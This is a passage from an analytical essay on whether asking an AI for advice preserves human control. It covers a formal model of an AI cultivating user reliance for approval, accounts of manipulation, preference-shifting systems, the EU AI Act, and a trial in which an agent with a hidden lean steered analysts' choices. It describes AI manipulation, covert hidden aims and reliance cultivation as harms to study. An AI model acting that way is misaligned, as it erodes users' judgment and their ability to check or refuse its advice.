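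The rule about messages loosens as reliance rises, so one might object that it is a straw man. A stricter inspector could hold every message to a fixed limit of 10 points. That would be an improvement, since the system would eventually break the limit if it gave a heavily reliant saver advice far from her usual course. But the limit would miss the build-up of reliance. A message that flatters the saver while telling her to do exactly what she had planned doesn't change her behaviour, yet it still raises her reliance. The inspector would also have to keep watching after launch, so the check would no longer be a one-time check. Oberman excludes checks that adapt during use from his paper.

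The theorem rules out a guarantee that doesn't depend on how long the relationship lasts, but it doesn't imply that every deployment ends in a large loss. A certificate that covered the deployment as well as the model might do better. Oberman shows, for instance, that capping influence at a level the conversation cannot raise, or regularly wiping the system's memory, would bound or prevent part of the problem.

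Harm can also occur without any build-up of influence, because a person who defers only occasionally may still take an action that cannot be undone. Suppose the saver follows her adviser a constant 5 per cent of the time and would not buy an annuity of her own accord. If adviser B recommends one every month, the chance that she has bought it is about 46 per cent after a year and 95 per cent after five. Oberman proves the general point with a similar example, in which low but constant reliance eventually moves the person into a bad state permanently. He therefore counts the worsening of her situation separately from the weakening of her control. When a decision can't be reversed, being able to disregard any single answer protects the requester much less than it seems to, because the adviser can repeat its recommendation and she has to refuse every time.

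### Where the assumptions matter

Oberman's motivating example fits his central theorem badly. His driver stops checking directions because they are usually right, so helpful answers make her reliant. But in the theorem's choice between answering and cultivating, a helpful answer adds nothing to reliance. The general equation allows answers to build reliance, but Oberman excludes this from the theorem to isolate the motive for cultivation. If good answers do make people reliant, the check will erode even where cultivation isn't worthwhile, and a $\gamma$ below 0.909 is less reassuring than the table suggests. This makes the weak version more plausible but less clearly a complaint, since relying more on a source that has proved reliable is often sensible.

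#### A person who reads the advice

In the model, a person either follows the advice or acts as though she had never seen it. Real people also do something in between, like the driver who reads the recommended turn as a clue and picks her own detour. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, instead model advice as information that recipients use to work out their own best moves.

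Oberman answers in a technical remark on what he calls the "reading human". Someone who may use the messages can also ignore them, so she can guarantee at least as much as she could without them, and his figures overstate her loss. Reading makes no difference at either end of the reliance scale. With no reliance, she already has everything she could secure alone, and with total reliance, she never carries out her own plan, however well she has read. Her guarantee therefore falls by the same total amount whether or not she reads. Whether it falls steadily between the two ends is an open question.

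The defenders can still argue that a careful reader might lose very little until her reliance was quite high, and nothing in the model excludes this. However, the remark is about the best plan a reader could adopt, and an actual reader may use the advice badly. When adviser C picks out true facts that make pensions look hopelessly complicated, the saver may form a worse plan "of her own" than if she had read nothing. The model would still count that month as independent. Because of the omission, the model overestimates the loss to skilled readers and may underestimate it for everyone else.

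#### Approval that rises with reliance

As Oberman notes, the motive to cultivate reliance depends entirely on the bonus $\alpha\varepsilon$. He gives a reason for the bonus but takes it as an assumption. People who depend on a service every day sometimes become its harshest critics, because its faults affect them more. If $\alpha$ were negative, cultivation would lower approval in two ways.

Whether the system cultivates also depends on the size of the bonus. In the main example, a system with $\gamma = 0.95$ cultivates for 64 rounds. Halving $\alpha$ to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.909 to about 0.952, so the same system would never cultivate. Letting reliance fade by 5 per cent a round has the same effect.

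Oberman's result shows that the motive can exist and which quantities decide whether it does. He did not fit any of these quantities to data, so the result gives no reason to expect a reliance of 47 per cent in any real assistant. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), an observational study of people who take subjective personal questions to chatbots, describes a feedback loop of this general kind between how users perceive a model, how they interact with it and how it behaves. The saver's question is partly subjective, since no reference book can tell her how much she should mind risk. On such questions she also has fewer chances to catch the adviser in a plain mistake, which is how people ordinarily correct misplaced trust.

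#### Wants and abilities that stay fixed

In the model, the person's goals never change, but she loses some of her ability to achieve them. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work and acknowledges the omission. He compares his model with three well-known accounts of power. In Robert Dahl's 1957 account, one party gets another to do something they would not otherwise do, which corresponds to $\varepsilon$. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options from being considered, which corresponds to the shrinking guarantee. In 1974, Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want so that they have no grievance to report, a power the model does not include.

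Assuming fixed goals leaves a serious gap in a theory of requests, because the power to start depends on the requester's wish to ask. Adviser C works largely by making the saver want to come back. A model with fixed goals can represent her following C's advice more often, but not her asking more often because she has come to enjoy being told that she is sensible.

In the model, her unaided ability also stays fixed at its level on the day she first asked, and this is the baseline against which her position is compared. But people who stop doing something tend to get worse at it. Oberman accepts that this decline would be a further loss, and that it could happen without any motive on the system's part. It would also leave her less able to manage in the months when she does decide for herself.

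#### One adviser and one person

All of Oberman's guarantees concern one person and one system, but the requester in the defenders' case can also show the answers to a friend or ask a professional. Such outside opinions are probably her best protection against the process in the model, and they should lower $\eta$ or raise $\delta$.

The friend and the professional protect her less if they consult the same system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the society-wide form of this problem as "gradual disempowerment". They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice. It can also weaken a less visible protection that comes from economies, cultures and states needing people to take part, which has made them serve people's interests to some extent. Oberman presents his model as a formal version of their central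 loop but does not claim that his results extend to a whole society. If an institution imposed a limit on influence from outside, its officials would have to set that limit, and they may be asking an assistant how to do it.

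## What separates informing a person from manipulating them

In Oberman's model, following advice counts as reliance whether a sound argument or the adviser's flattery persuaded the saver. But if every influence on her counted against the initiation check, even adviser A would fail. If no influence counted as long as she made the request and the decision herself, every adviser would pass and the check would mean very little. Both the defenders and the critics therefore need to distinguish informing her from manipulating her.

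Two recent definitions from work on AI distinguish manipulating a person from informing them in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes it as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. A definition based on awareness may not count a salesman who pesters a customer for an hour until she gives in, because she knew what he was doing. It may also count a doctor's reassuring tone of voice, because hardly anyone fully understands how such a tone affects them.

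The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. In one of its examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may well be justified. However, if an adviser manipulated the saver, even with a kind motive, her agreement would be poor evidence that she had judged the advice and found it good, and the initiation check depends on her judgment.

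### Influence a person does not notice

In an influential 2019 account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. This definition fits the effects of wording well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. A patient hears the figure but probably doesn't notice that the wording has influenced her.

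A requester can allow for a sales pitch only if she recognises it as one. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's aim than those of people without the interface. The interface also explained how the tactics worked and what harm they might do, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of revealing what was hidden. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier work in which disclosure backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

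The main counterexample is nagging. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parent can see both what he is doing and why, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. Some philosophers reply that only the influencer's intention has to be hidden, but the teenager's intention is obvious too. Hidden influence can also be harmless. A clear typeface may help the saver follow an argument without her noticing, but nobody would say it had manipulated her.

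### Influence that bypasses or damages reasoning

Other accounts define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. The clearest case is subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink without thinking about it. (Real subliminal advertising is probably much weaker.)

If manipulation has to bypass reasoning completely, very little qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with ten everyday tactics, including charm, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgment, and none of them stops the target from deliberating. But a definition that counts any non-rational influence is far too broad, because it includes graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and a job candidate's smart clothes.

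More promising versions say that manipulation damages reasoning without bypassing it. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo describes it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for a bad reason. For example, a salesman might recommend the same fund to everyone. His customer may think hard about what he says, but he would have recommended the fund whatever her situation was.

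However, these versions need an account of which reasons count. Suppose the saver dreads a market fall, and an actuary calculates that she would still do better by staying invested. An adviser who calms her with a pleasant story may bring her closer to the actuary's answer while making her ignore something she cares about. Whether this damages her response to reasons depends on whether her dread was itself a reason or only kept her from seeing one.

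### Influence that produces a faulty state of mind

In 1996, Noggle proposed that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for each. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago is the classic case, since he gives Othello false beliefs, and suspicions and jealousy that the facts don't justify.

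On this account, people can manipulate others with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells a friend about recent plane crashes to keep him from boarding a plane. The crashes happened, but the friend now gives them too much attention and feels more fear than the risk warrants.

Nagging is a problem here too, because it can work without giving the parent a false belief or misplaced emotion. In his 2025 version, the Mistake Account, Noggle says that such pressure works by making people act against their own better judgment, which is also a mistake. But a parent might give in after reasonably deciding that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, in which case the nagging worked without causing a mistake.

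It is also unclear whose standard determines what counts as faulty. Some philosophers use the influencer's own standard, so that a manipulator must be trying to induce what he regards as a bad reason or an inappropriate emotion. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account influencer-centred because it defines manipulative acts by what an agent intentionally does to someone's attitudes. The influencer's own standard works reasonably well for people, but it is hard to apply to a chat adviser, because it is hard to establish what the adviser regards as a bad reason, or whether it regards anything as one. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which needs a further condition to avoid counting an honest misprint in a table of fund charges as manipulation.

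The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase some behaviour. The algorithm might settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation needs no intent, that the algorithm only does something resembling manipulation, or that its designers were careless about how it would affect people. The choice between these descriptions matters for blame, and intent also bears on whether a system is an agent. The choice matters much less for human initiation as a check, because the saver's judgment is affected in the same way whichever description is right.

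### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe four axes along which definitions of AI manipulation can differ, but don't settle on one definition. An investigator could examine each axis separately.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. For example, a video service rewarded for watch time could earn more by drawing users into a long series that they keep watching only because they have already spent hours on it. But a system may not learn what its training rewards. It may also manipulate people without this incentive, for instance by imitating manipulative text from the internet.

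On one definition, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes systematic behaviour from accidents. A system that tries random actions during training might once do something covert and harmful, but it would be odd to call that manipulation. However, researchers don't agree on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires.

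Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she does not. The nagged parent doesn't fit neatly into either group, since he may resent the pressure but can easily refuse.

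If manipulation is defined as influence that harms a person, harm could mean leaving her worse off than she would have been without the action. This definition covers the cases that most need preventing, but it misses influences that seem manipulative and do good. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort. Calling all intentional influence manipulative would avoid the need to judge harm, but it would condemn a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help a student learn.

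The axes allow a mixed verdict, which may be the most accurate one. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, and that cases resemble the clear examples to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, identifying the feature that worries people is more useful than agreeing on a definition. Here, that feature is damage to the requester's ability to judge and reject an answer.

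### Verdicts on the three advisers

The table applies these accounts to the saver's three advisers. Each cell gives a judgment on whether the adviser manipulates her.

| Account | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if she takes it for a neutral adviser | Yes, if she misses the pattern in its praise |
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Probably not, since she still deliberates |
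| Damaging reason | No | Yes, because it argues for the annuity whatever her circumstances | Yes |
| Faulty state of mind | No | Only if she ends up with a lopsided view | Yes, because she underrates her own judgment |
| Four axes | Little covertness or harm | Systematic, with uncertain harm | Systematic and mostly covert, with growing harm |

Adviser A passes, but it still influences her, because any adviser has to decide which facts to include and which to put first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even accurate nutrition labels may lead shoppers to think more about health and less about taste. Every presentation pushes the reader somewhere, and some people conclude that choosing one deliberately can't be manipulative. The entry counters with the example of a crowded subway car, where a passenger can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a rival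 out of the door on the way to a job interview. Adviser A's choices are defensible because it picks facts that bear on her decision, and different facts about her would favour different options.

Adviser C counts as manipulative on every account except the one that requires manipulation to bypass reasoning altogether. It makes the saver doubt her own judgment so that she relies on its advice, which is one of the encyclopedia's ten everyday tactics, though C does this with true facts. She can see that C praises her, but she is less likely to notice that the praise is warmest when she has taken its advice, because she would have to compare conversations several months apart.

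Adviser B is the hard case, and researchers have since tested something close to it on analysts. Everything B tells the saver is true, and it argues openly for the annuity. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) contrasts open advocacy with the covert pursuit of an aim that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. On that view, B would be an advocate if a notice on the screen said that it always recommends annuities, but the same words could be manipulation without the notice.

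Her interpretation of the recommendation explains why a notice would matter. Suppose she thinks at first that the annuity has a 50 per cent chance of being her better option. She believes that the adviser recommends annuities to 80 per cent of the people they suit and 20 per cent of the people they don't. When it recommends one to her, she should raise her estimate to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

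But B recommends the annuity to everyone, so both 0.8 and 0.2 should be 1, and her estimate should stay at 0.5. Her estimate has moved by 30 percentage points because she misunderstands how B chooses its conclusion, although B has told her nothing false.

Even if she knew about the bias, adviser B would still influence her by choosing which facts to present. If she mentioned poor health, B might reply that a fixed income would spare her from managing investments while she was ill. That may be true, but she would have to think for herself of the reason poor health counts against an ordinary annuity, which is that the payments usually stop at death. She can still correct for B's influence by asking about staying invested, because B will answer correctly, whereas C gradually takes away her ability to correct it by making her distrust her own judgment. B therefore manipulates her if it passes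 for neutral. If she knows what it is doing, it is closer to a one-sided advocate, and the check survives as long as she remembers to look for the other side.

### When the advice changes what a person wants

Adviser C also gives the saver a new want, since she comes to look forward to their monthly conversations. This kind of influence is hard to judge by her preferences, because it has changed them.

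*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the assistant maximises her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but is truly satisfied. She endorses what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

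In a simpler example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, he rates being left alone at 10 per round and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Let $\theta_t$ be Bob's state of mind in round $t$, including his preferences, and let $R_\theta(a)$ be the rating he gives to action $a$ in state $\theta$. One could add up the ratings from his initial state, $R_{\theta_0}(a_t)$, from his state at each moment, $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$, or from his final state. These are the totals for three rounds, calculated from the payoffs that Carroll and colleagues give:

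| Preferences used as the standard | Show conspiracy theories every round | Leave him alone | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Show them |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 | Show them |

If Bob's final preferences are the standard, a system can justify changing them simply by succeeding in doing so. This holds even for one round, because Bob then looks back on the conspiracy theories as worth 100, whereas he would have rated being left alone at 10. Judging each moment by his preferences at that moment is slightly more cautious. Over two rounds, the conspiracy theories total 0 and leaving him alone totals 20, so the conspiracy theories score higher only from the third round. If he came to rate them at 20 instead of 100, they would score higher only from the thirteenth round.

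Using his initial preferences would protect this Bob, but it would also preserve whatever preferences a person started with. If Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and even turn him back if he changed his mind.

The numbers alone don't determine whether a change is good. Carroll and colleagues give the same payoffs as Bob's to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but she is glad of them once she has exercised. Many people would want to protect Bob from the system but would let the trainer nudge Diana, although one could argue that it should respect her wish to be left alone. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, any rule based only on these ratings must treat them the same way. Telling them apart requires further facts, such as whether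 the influence worked through evidence that the person could assess. The accounts of manipulation are relevant again here because they concern how a change comes about.

#### Consent before the change

One natural proposal is to ask people in advance. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. People can also consent to being changed, as when someone asks a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics. If Diana had asked her trainer the day before to ignore her complaints, the trainer's nudging would look much less like manipulation.

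People may consent to a change without knowing what it will be like. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his assistant honoured that wish by motivating him to become one, he would find that he disliked the life and would be persistently unhappy.

The timing of the consent also matters. If the saver agrees before her first conversation, adviser C hasn't influenced her decision, but she knows little about what she is agreeing to. By the tenth month she knows what the conversations are like, but C may have made her willing to continue. Asking her at both points would at least reveal any change in her answer, although it wouldn't show which answer was better.

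#### Endorsement after full disclosure

One could instead ask people afterwards, once they know how the system influenced them. The most ambitious version would be to find out what a person would say if she were fully informed, impartial and calm. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such a state, or that researchers can reliably infer what she would say in it from the biased answers people actually give.

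A more modest version would tell the saver what C had done and ask whether she still approved. If she were angry to learn how C had timed its praise, that would be good evidence that the influence had depended on her not noticing. Her approval would be weaker evidence. Bob, for example, could learn exactly how he became a conspiracy theorist and feel grateful, because he would judge the explanation by his new standards. Smith and colleagues showed that disclosure can limit a change in belief during a conversation, which is a different task from reversing a preference someone already holds.

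#### Agreement between the earlier and later selves

Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing a system to act only when every version of the person would find its policy at least as good as doing nothing. This would stop the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since his original self rates that policy at −300 over three rounds and being left alone at 30. But it would also stop Diana's trainer from acting, because the numbers in her case are the same. The rule could often allow Adviser A to act, since a saver may want to be told about a fund's charges both before and after she learns of them. It is safe but so restrictive that, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, doing nothing may be the only policy that satisfies it.

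The initiation check doesn't require anyone to decide which version of the saver is right. If C produced her wish to ask, her later approval doesn't restore the check. The 2024 paper measures influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the system to how they would have developed without it. This comparison would detect C's effect on her, but it would also count anything A taught her that changed what she wanted, so one would still have to ask how each change came about.

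### The line in Article 5(1)(a)

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative uses of AI. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) examines the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. A court would apply the final wording, but the draft shows how legislators tried to turn these ideas into a rule.

The draft banned selling, supplying or using a system that used subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, under certain conditions. The aim or effect had to be to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person also had to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm to her or others. The ban on subliminal techniques had an exception for approved therapeutic uses to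 which the person had given specific informed consent.

This wording combines several of the philosophical accounts. The word "subliminal" reflects the concern with hidden influence, and impairing an informed decision is a way of damaging reasoning. Under the draft, nobody had to intend the effect on behaviour, but the technique still had to be subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Franklin and colleagues suggest judging purpose by a system's behaviour, so an AI could count as acting purposefully if it behaved as though it were planning to influence someone.

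Franklin and colleagues also recommend defining subliminal techniques broadly, to include cases where a person notices a message but probably doesn't notice how it influences her. That might cover adviser B if she believed it was neutral. They propose that an informed decision should require comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement makes the test partly circular, because the draft identified prohibited manipulation partly by whether it impaired an informed decision.

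Adviser B would probably escape the draft's prohibition even if its methods qualified, because an annuity is a defensible choice and significant harm would be hard to show. Adviser C might escape for longer, because for months it changes only how much the saver trusts it and how much she enjoys asking, and she may not make any important decisions in that time. Franklin and colleagues point out that a system could distort someone's preferences now and affect her behaviour only much later, so they would extend the prohibition to distorting preferences. Their amendment would cover C earlier, but regulators would have to decide which changes in preferences count as distortions, and would face the same difficulty as with Bob and Diana.

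## How far AI outputs change what people choose

Adviser B tells the saver nothing false, but it argues for the annuity whatever she says about herself. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave professional analysts an AI agent that behaved similarly. Anthropic's post about the experiment, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. That assumption is close to the independence condition, and the experiment is probably the most direct test of it so far.

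### Analysts and an agent with a hidden lean

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), report a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended either expanding the programme or ending it. According to KIberblick's German account of the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the work took about an hour and the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

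*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the list of four choices that the analysts faced before the recommendation. A competent analyst could defend either option in each. The analysts could measure output by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms by their levels of output, with adjustments, or by how much each group had changed over time. They could assess every member farm or only the enrolled ones, and they could weight farms equally or by how much they produced. A separate coin flip decided which option the agent would favour in each of these choices and in the recommendation.

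The analysts did not know about the coin flips. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for its option, not distort the data, and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. Because a coin flip decided which side the agent took, agreement well above half has to come from the agent's influence, rather than from the agent and analyst having learned from the same textbooks.

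Across the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, gives the rates as 92 per cent for the measure of output, 90 per cent for the weighting, 82 per cent for the method of comparison and 81 per cent for which farms to include.

Herdagdelen and colleagues also express the effect as 72 percentage points, the difference that the agent's lean made to the chance of choosing a given option. They don't use Oberman's model, but the figure translates directly into it. Suppose an analyst left alone would choose option A with probability $q$, and follows the agent a share $\varepsilon$ of the time. Then

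$$P(A \mid \text{lean to } A) - P(A \mid \text{lean to } B) = \bigl[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q\bigr] - (1-\varepsilon)q = \varepsilon.$$

The difference equals the analyst's reliance whatever $q$ is, so the analysts' reliance in Oberman's terms was about 0.72. In his main example, a system needed 64 rounds of cultivation to raise a person's reliance from zero to 0.47. The analysts passed that level in one sitting. They may already have trusted such tools from earlier work, which would fit his claim that influence has to be built up first. Or they may have agreed because agreeing had few downsides for them.

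If the analysts had little to lose by agreeing with the agent, the 0.72 figure applies mostly to close calls. A person in Oberman's model follows bad messages as readily as good ones. The trial, however, offered only options that an expert could defend, so it doesn't show that the analysts would have followed the agent when it was clearly wrong.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro with a total of 3,132 participants, who were not experts. They answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. When people saw a suggestion, they became far less willing to admit ignorance, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong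 ones weakened the effect only slightly. Real assistants are not always wrong, so the loss of accuracy is little evidence about everyday use. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a person who feels sure has less reason to look for a second source.

### When the agent contradicted a stated view

An analyst with no opinion about weighting gives up little by adopting the agent's. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77 per cent of the decisions, and that the researchers suspect many analysts had no view at that point. The article compares this to anchoring, an effect Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, in which the first number mentioned in a discussion pulls later estimates towards it. The 86 per cent therefore includes both people whom the agent persuaded and people who let its suggestion stand.

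Analysts who had already taken a side are a better test of people's power to disregard an AI agent's advice. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, says that these analysts changed their choice 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed with them. The 6 per cent matters because some people change their minds during an analysis whatever anyone tells them. The trial's own estimate of the difference is 53 percentage points.

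The 60 per cent figure probably comes from only a couple of dozen decisions. Fifty analysts making four choices each gives 200 decisions. If the analyst spoke first in the remaining 23 per cent, that leaves about 46, and the coin would have set the agent against the analyst in roughly half of those. The difference from 6 per cent is still too large to put down to luck, but the true figure could easily be 45 or 75 per cent. Analysts also kept their choice against a well-argued case in two of every five such decisions, so the power to disregard hadn't disappeared.

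Advice is also meant to change people's minds through good arguments. But there were good arguments on both sides, and the analysts mostly heard one set. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose the other option. In 39 per cent of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, though nothing prevented them from asking. In those cases, the power to direct failed more than the power to disregard an answer, because the analysts never asked the useful question of what someone would say for the other method.

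Questioning an agent may not always be enough to oversee it. Randazzo's work on professionals who check a model's output describes models that respond to challenges with more arguments for their output. An analyst who challenges an agent's method, as a careful overseer should, may receive three more paragraphs in its favour and come away more convinced than before.

None of this required trickery. An inspector who searched the transcripts for flattery, threats or false statements would presumably have found little, since the agent was instructed to be honest. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of 10,101 people, found that how often a model attempted manipulation did not track how much it affected people. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to find out whether the requester still exercises her own judgment, though it may be a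 reasonable way to assess a system's conduct.

### The final recommendation

The agent had much less direct effect on the recommendation itself. Mediafax reports that 54 per cent of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered these four effects for testing in advance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent's lean made no difference.

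| Effect of the agent's lean on | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts chose in the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Whether analysts abandoned a side they had taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| Which policy they recommended | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

The last two results are not significant at the usual 0.05 level. TecnoAndroid adds that the effect on the recommendation is significant without adjustment for the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.037), but that both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which test for an effect in only one direction. If so, a two-tailed test would roughly double them, and neither would be significant.

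The sample is too small to show that the analysts kept control of the decision that counted, a finding that would have supported request-gating. With about 25 analysts on each side, the raw difference of 18 points has, by a rough calculation, a margin of error of about 27 points in either direction. The data are therefore consistent with anything from the agent having no effect on the recommendation to its moving it by 40 points.

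There is also good reason to expect a smaller direct effect at this stage. By the time they wrote the recommendation, the analysts had a numerical estimate, and the programme had to raise productivity by 3 to 4 per cent to be worth expanding, Obozrevatel reports. An agent arguing for expansion had to contend with that estimate. But the agent had already influenced how the analysts arrived at it. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme from the coin flips on the analytical choices alone, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common recommendation.

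This analysis was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating with new people before anyone relies on the exact figure. The mechanism is plausible, though. If an adviser persuades the saver to compare her options by guaranteed monthly income, the annuity will win. If it persuades her to compare them by how much she could leave to her children, staying invested will probably win. Either way, she makes the final comparison herself and correctly, and the adviser never has to recommend anything. Karnofsky and Drexler both placed the safeguard at the point where a person looks over the options and picks one, but the trial suggests that much of the influence may already have happened by then.

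### What the analysts said afterwards

Most of the analysts didn't describe the agent as the source of their choices. They usually remembered their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent of those who answered the closing questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

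The trial doesn't show that the other participants were hiding something, though some press reports imply it by saying that only 15 per cent "admitted" taking arguments from the AI. Someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will naturally talk about farms, not about where she first heard the argument. People do the same with things they learned from a lecturer or a newspaper.

KIberblick reports that none of the analysts suspected that someone had set the agent's position, and that those who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. Obozrevatel adds that the agent influenced people who called the recommendation their own about as much as people who said the agent had played the leading role. So people's feeling of having decided for themselves was almost no guide to whether they had. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied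 on AI won't fully measure its influence.

Favourable reports from users may not show whether an assistant has changed what they choose. An ethnography of 51 daily users found people who reported gains in agency, and they may well be right. A person who can now draft a contract or analyse a dataset is well placed to know that she couldn't do it before. It is harder for her to know whether she would have drafted a different contract without the assistant's suggestions. Users can therefore gain new abilities while losing some control over their choices, and interviews pick up mostly the gains.

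The trial also contains some evidence of benefits. Eleven further analysts chose to work without an agent. According to Mediafax, they took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 for those with the agent, and six of the eleven made serious methodological errors, against three of the fifty with the agent. The groups are not comparable, because the eleven picked their own condition and had less experience on average. Still, losing some independence over close calls may be worthwhile if it helps an analyst avoid a serious error, and the cooperative would probably agree. But that considers only the quality of the work. If people rely on the analyst to catch the agent's mistakes, they need her judgment to be independent of the agent, even where the agent usually does better.

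### How far the result carries over

The researchers told the agent to take sides, and Obozrevatel says they deliberately made its leanings stronger than normal to measure the effect. In everyday work the influence may be weaker, depending on the expert's own views, the clarity of the task and the model. The study used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Experienced farm economists might have resisted the influence more.

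The researchers registered their plan of analysis publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. Registration is supposed to stop researchers from choosing their tests after seeing which ones work. An effect of 72 points doesn't depend on such choices, but the borderline result for the recommendation might, which is another reason not to rely on it much in either direction. Anthropic makes the agent, two of the three researchers work there, and the third came through its fellowship programme, although the findings are not favourable to the product.

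The trial may understate the problem in one respect. The coin gave different analysts' agents different leans, so their influence pulled in opposite directions across the group. Ordinary agents' leans are not random. When the researchers ran an agent without telling it to take sides, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, KIberblick reports. If fifty separate teams used that agent and followed it as often as these analysts did, most would make the same choices, and each might take the others' agreement as independent confirmation.

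### Ordinary conversations

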